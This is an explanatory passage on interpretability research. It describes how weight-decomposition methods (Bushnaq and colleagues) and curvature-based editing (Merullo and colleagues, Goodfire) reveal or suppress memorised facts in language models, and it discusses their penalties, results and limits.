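With only two sentences to fit, a decomposition can easily produce made-up parts that fit them. This can also happen on a larger scale. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which each training example gets its own set of weights, chosen only to give the right output on that example, and one more part makes everything sum to the original weights. Only one part would matter on each input, but the parts would just list the training data and reveal nothing about the network.

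To prevent this, they require that the parts judged unimportant on an input can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. An auxiliary network gives each part an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. During training, the method multiplies each part by a number between g and 1 and penalises any change in the model's output. It picks some of these numbers at random and optimises others to change the output as much as possible. An invented table fails because leaving on the parts for other examples changes the output.

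The requirement excludes only tables that the network doesn't contain. Suppose earlier layers give each of 500 basketball players a nearly orthogonal code k_t, and a weight matrix maps every code to the same basketball vector v. The sum of the 500 associations is v(Σ_t k_t)ᵀ, which has rank one. A decomposition could therefore use a single part for all 500 facts and easily pass the counting test. But that part's input vector would be the sum of the 500 codes, so the only way to find out which players it covers would be to test them one by one.

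Bushnaq and colleagues try to break up such bundles by penalising parts that are important often. Ignoring a constant factor, the penalty for a part that is fully important at n tokens in a batch, and unimportant elsewhere, is n log₂(1 + n). If each of the 500 players appears once, the penalty for a single part covering all of them is 500 × log₂ 501, or about 4,480. With a separate part for each player, the total is 500 × log₂ 2 = 500. For arbitrary facts stored this way, the penalty favours one part per player, so even a perfect decomposition would recover the rows of the table without reducing their number.

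### What the 67-million-parameter decomposition contains

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large text dataset. They divided its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 were in use and an average of 205 mattered at each token. When they repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many available parts, the number in use hardly changed, whereas the number of transcoder features grew with the size of the dictionary. The number of parts in use is therefore better evidence about the model than the number of transcoder features.

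However, the decomposition is incomplete. Using only the parts with some importance at each token raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about the level the original model had reached after 12% of its training. When an optimiser searched for harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant parts, the output changed moderately after 20 steps and drastically after 320.

The paper shows little about memorised associations. Its case studies cover choosing a pronoun, closing a bracket and changing how the model completes emoticons. The example closest to recall is "The princess lost her crown", where the model has to predict "her" after "lost". A part in the first MLP layer responds to "princess", to female names and to other words associated with women, though also in some unrelated contexts. Attention later carries this information to "lost". One part thus supplies an attribute shared by many words.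 But being female belongs to the meaning of "princess", so in Beckmann's terms the association is conceptual, while the link between an athlete and a sport is factual.

The pronoun example also shows that a small explanation can be misleading. Six parts were enough to raise the probability of "her" from 59% to 90%, but when an optimiser could switch the other parts partly on or off, the probability fell below 0.05%. An explanation that held up better against such changes needed 150 parts, and the probability still dropped to 44%. For the matching sentence about a prince, Bushnaq and colleagues found 160 parts, 95 of which also appeared in the explanation for the princess, so the second association needed only 65 new parts. A similar comparison across hundreds of athletes would show whether the number of parts grows more slowly than the number of facts.

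The total of 10,000 parts in use is a poor guide to how many facts the model stores, because it includes only parts whose average importance exceeds one in a million. A part that was essential only for one athlete would fall below that threshold if the athlete's name came up once in ten million tokens.

The method also doesn't explain the central step of the lookup, in which neurons combine the first name with the surname. It splits W_in and W_out, the matrices on either side of those neurons, separately. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs show how strongly parts influence one another on a prompt, but not the function that connects them. Their preliminary tests suggest that the parts interact at the neurons more simply than they might have. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) decomposes the larger models GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, using up to 36,864 components.

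### Sorting the weights by curvature

Goodfire's method for suppressing memorised content also splits weight matrices into rank-one parts, but orders them by how sharply the loss curves when the weights change along each part. Memorised content tends to lie in the parts with the least curvature, since few examples depend on them.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, estimate the curvature from two sets of statistics for each MLP matrix. One describes the activations that enter the matrix, with main directions v_j and average squared sizes μ_j. The other describes the gradients of the loss at its output, with main directions u_i and average squared sizes λ_i. The matrix is then

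W = Σ_ij C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j

and the estimated curvature for each part is λ_i μ_j. It is high when inputs often point along v_j and the loss is sensitive to changes along u_i. The edit keeps the parts with the highest curvature until they make up a chosen share of the total, then sets the others to zero. With λ = (4, 1) and μ = (3, 1), for example, the four products are 12, 4, 3 and 1. To keep at least 90% of the total of 20, one keeps the first three parts and removes the last, however large its weight C₂₂ is.

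Merullo and colleagues applied this to OLMo-2 7B, using about 20 million tokens of text to estimate the curvature. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, activations along the flattest half of the directions were 23% stronger for memorised passages than for other text. Along the 10% of directions with the highest curvature, they were 26% stronger for the other text. According to Goodfire, removing the flat parts reduced performance on pure memorisation tasks to between 3 and 16% of its original level. The edit also suppressed memorised quotations that were not used to estimate the curvature, but the researchers used a small set of known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit and how strongly.

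Logical reasoning stayed intact or improved slightly after the edit. The model got worse at answering factual questions from memory but not when the prompt supplied the relevant information, so the edit did not simply damage its ability to answer questions. This is good evidence that factual recall relies on weights with narrow uses, as one would expect if the model stores facts much like entries in a table.

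However, sorting weights this way doesn't reveal what the entries are. Averages over a large body of text determine the directions u_i and v_j, so there is no reason for a single part to correspond to a single fact. Anyone who removes the flat parts has to test the model afterwards to learn which facts are gone. Goodfire says the edit can be heavy-handed and miss some memorised passages. On the counting test, the method separates very many facts from other abilities with one measure, but it doesn't explain any individual fact.

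A computation that relies on flat directions may still have readable steps. The edit also hurt arithmetic. In one word problem, the edited model kept its chain of reasoning but got the final calculation wrong. Yet Ameisen and colleagues found some of their clearest intermediate features in arithmetic, such as the one for numbers ending in 6 and 9. The two studies used different models, so the edit may not have removed the features that Ameisen and colleagues describe. But a model may need a readable rule for adding two numbers as rarely as it needs a stored fact, which would make the rule's directions just as flat.
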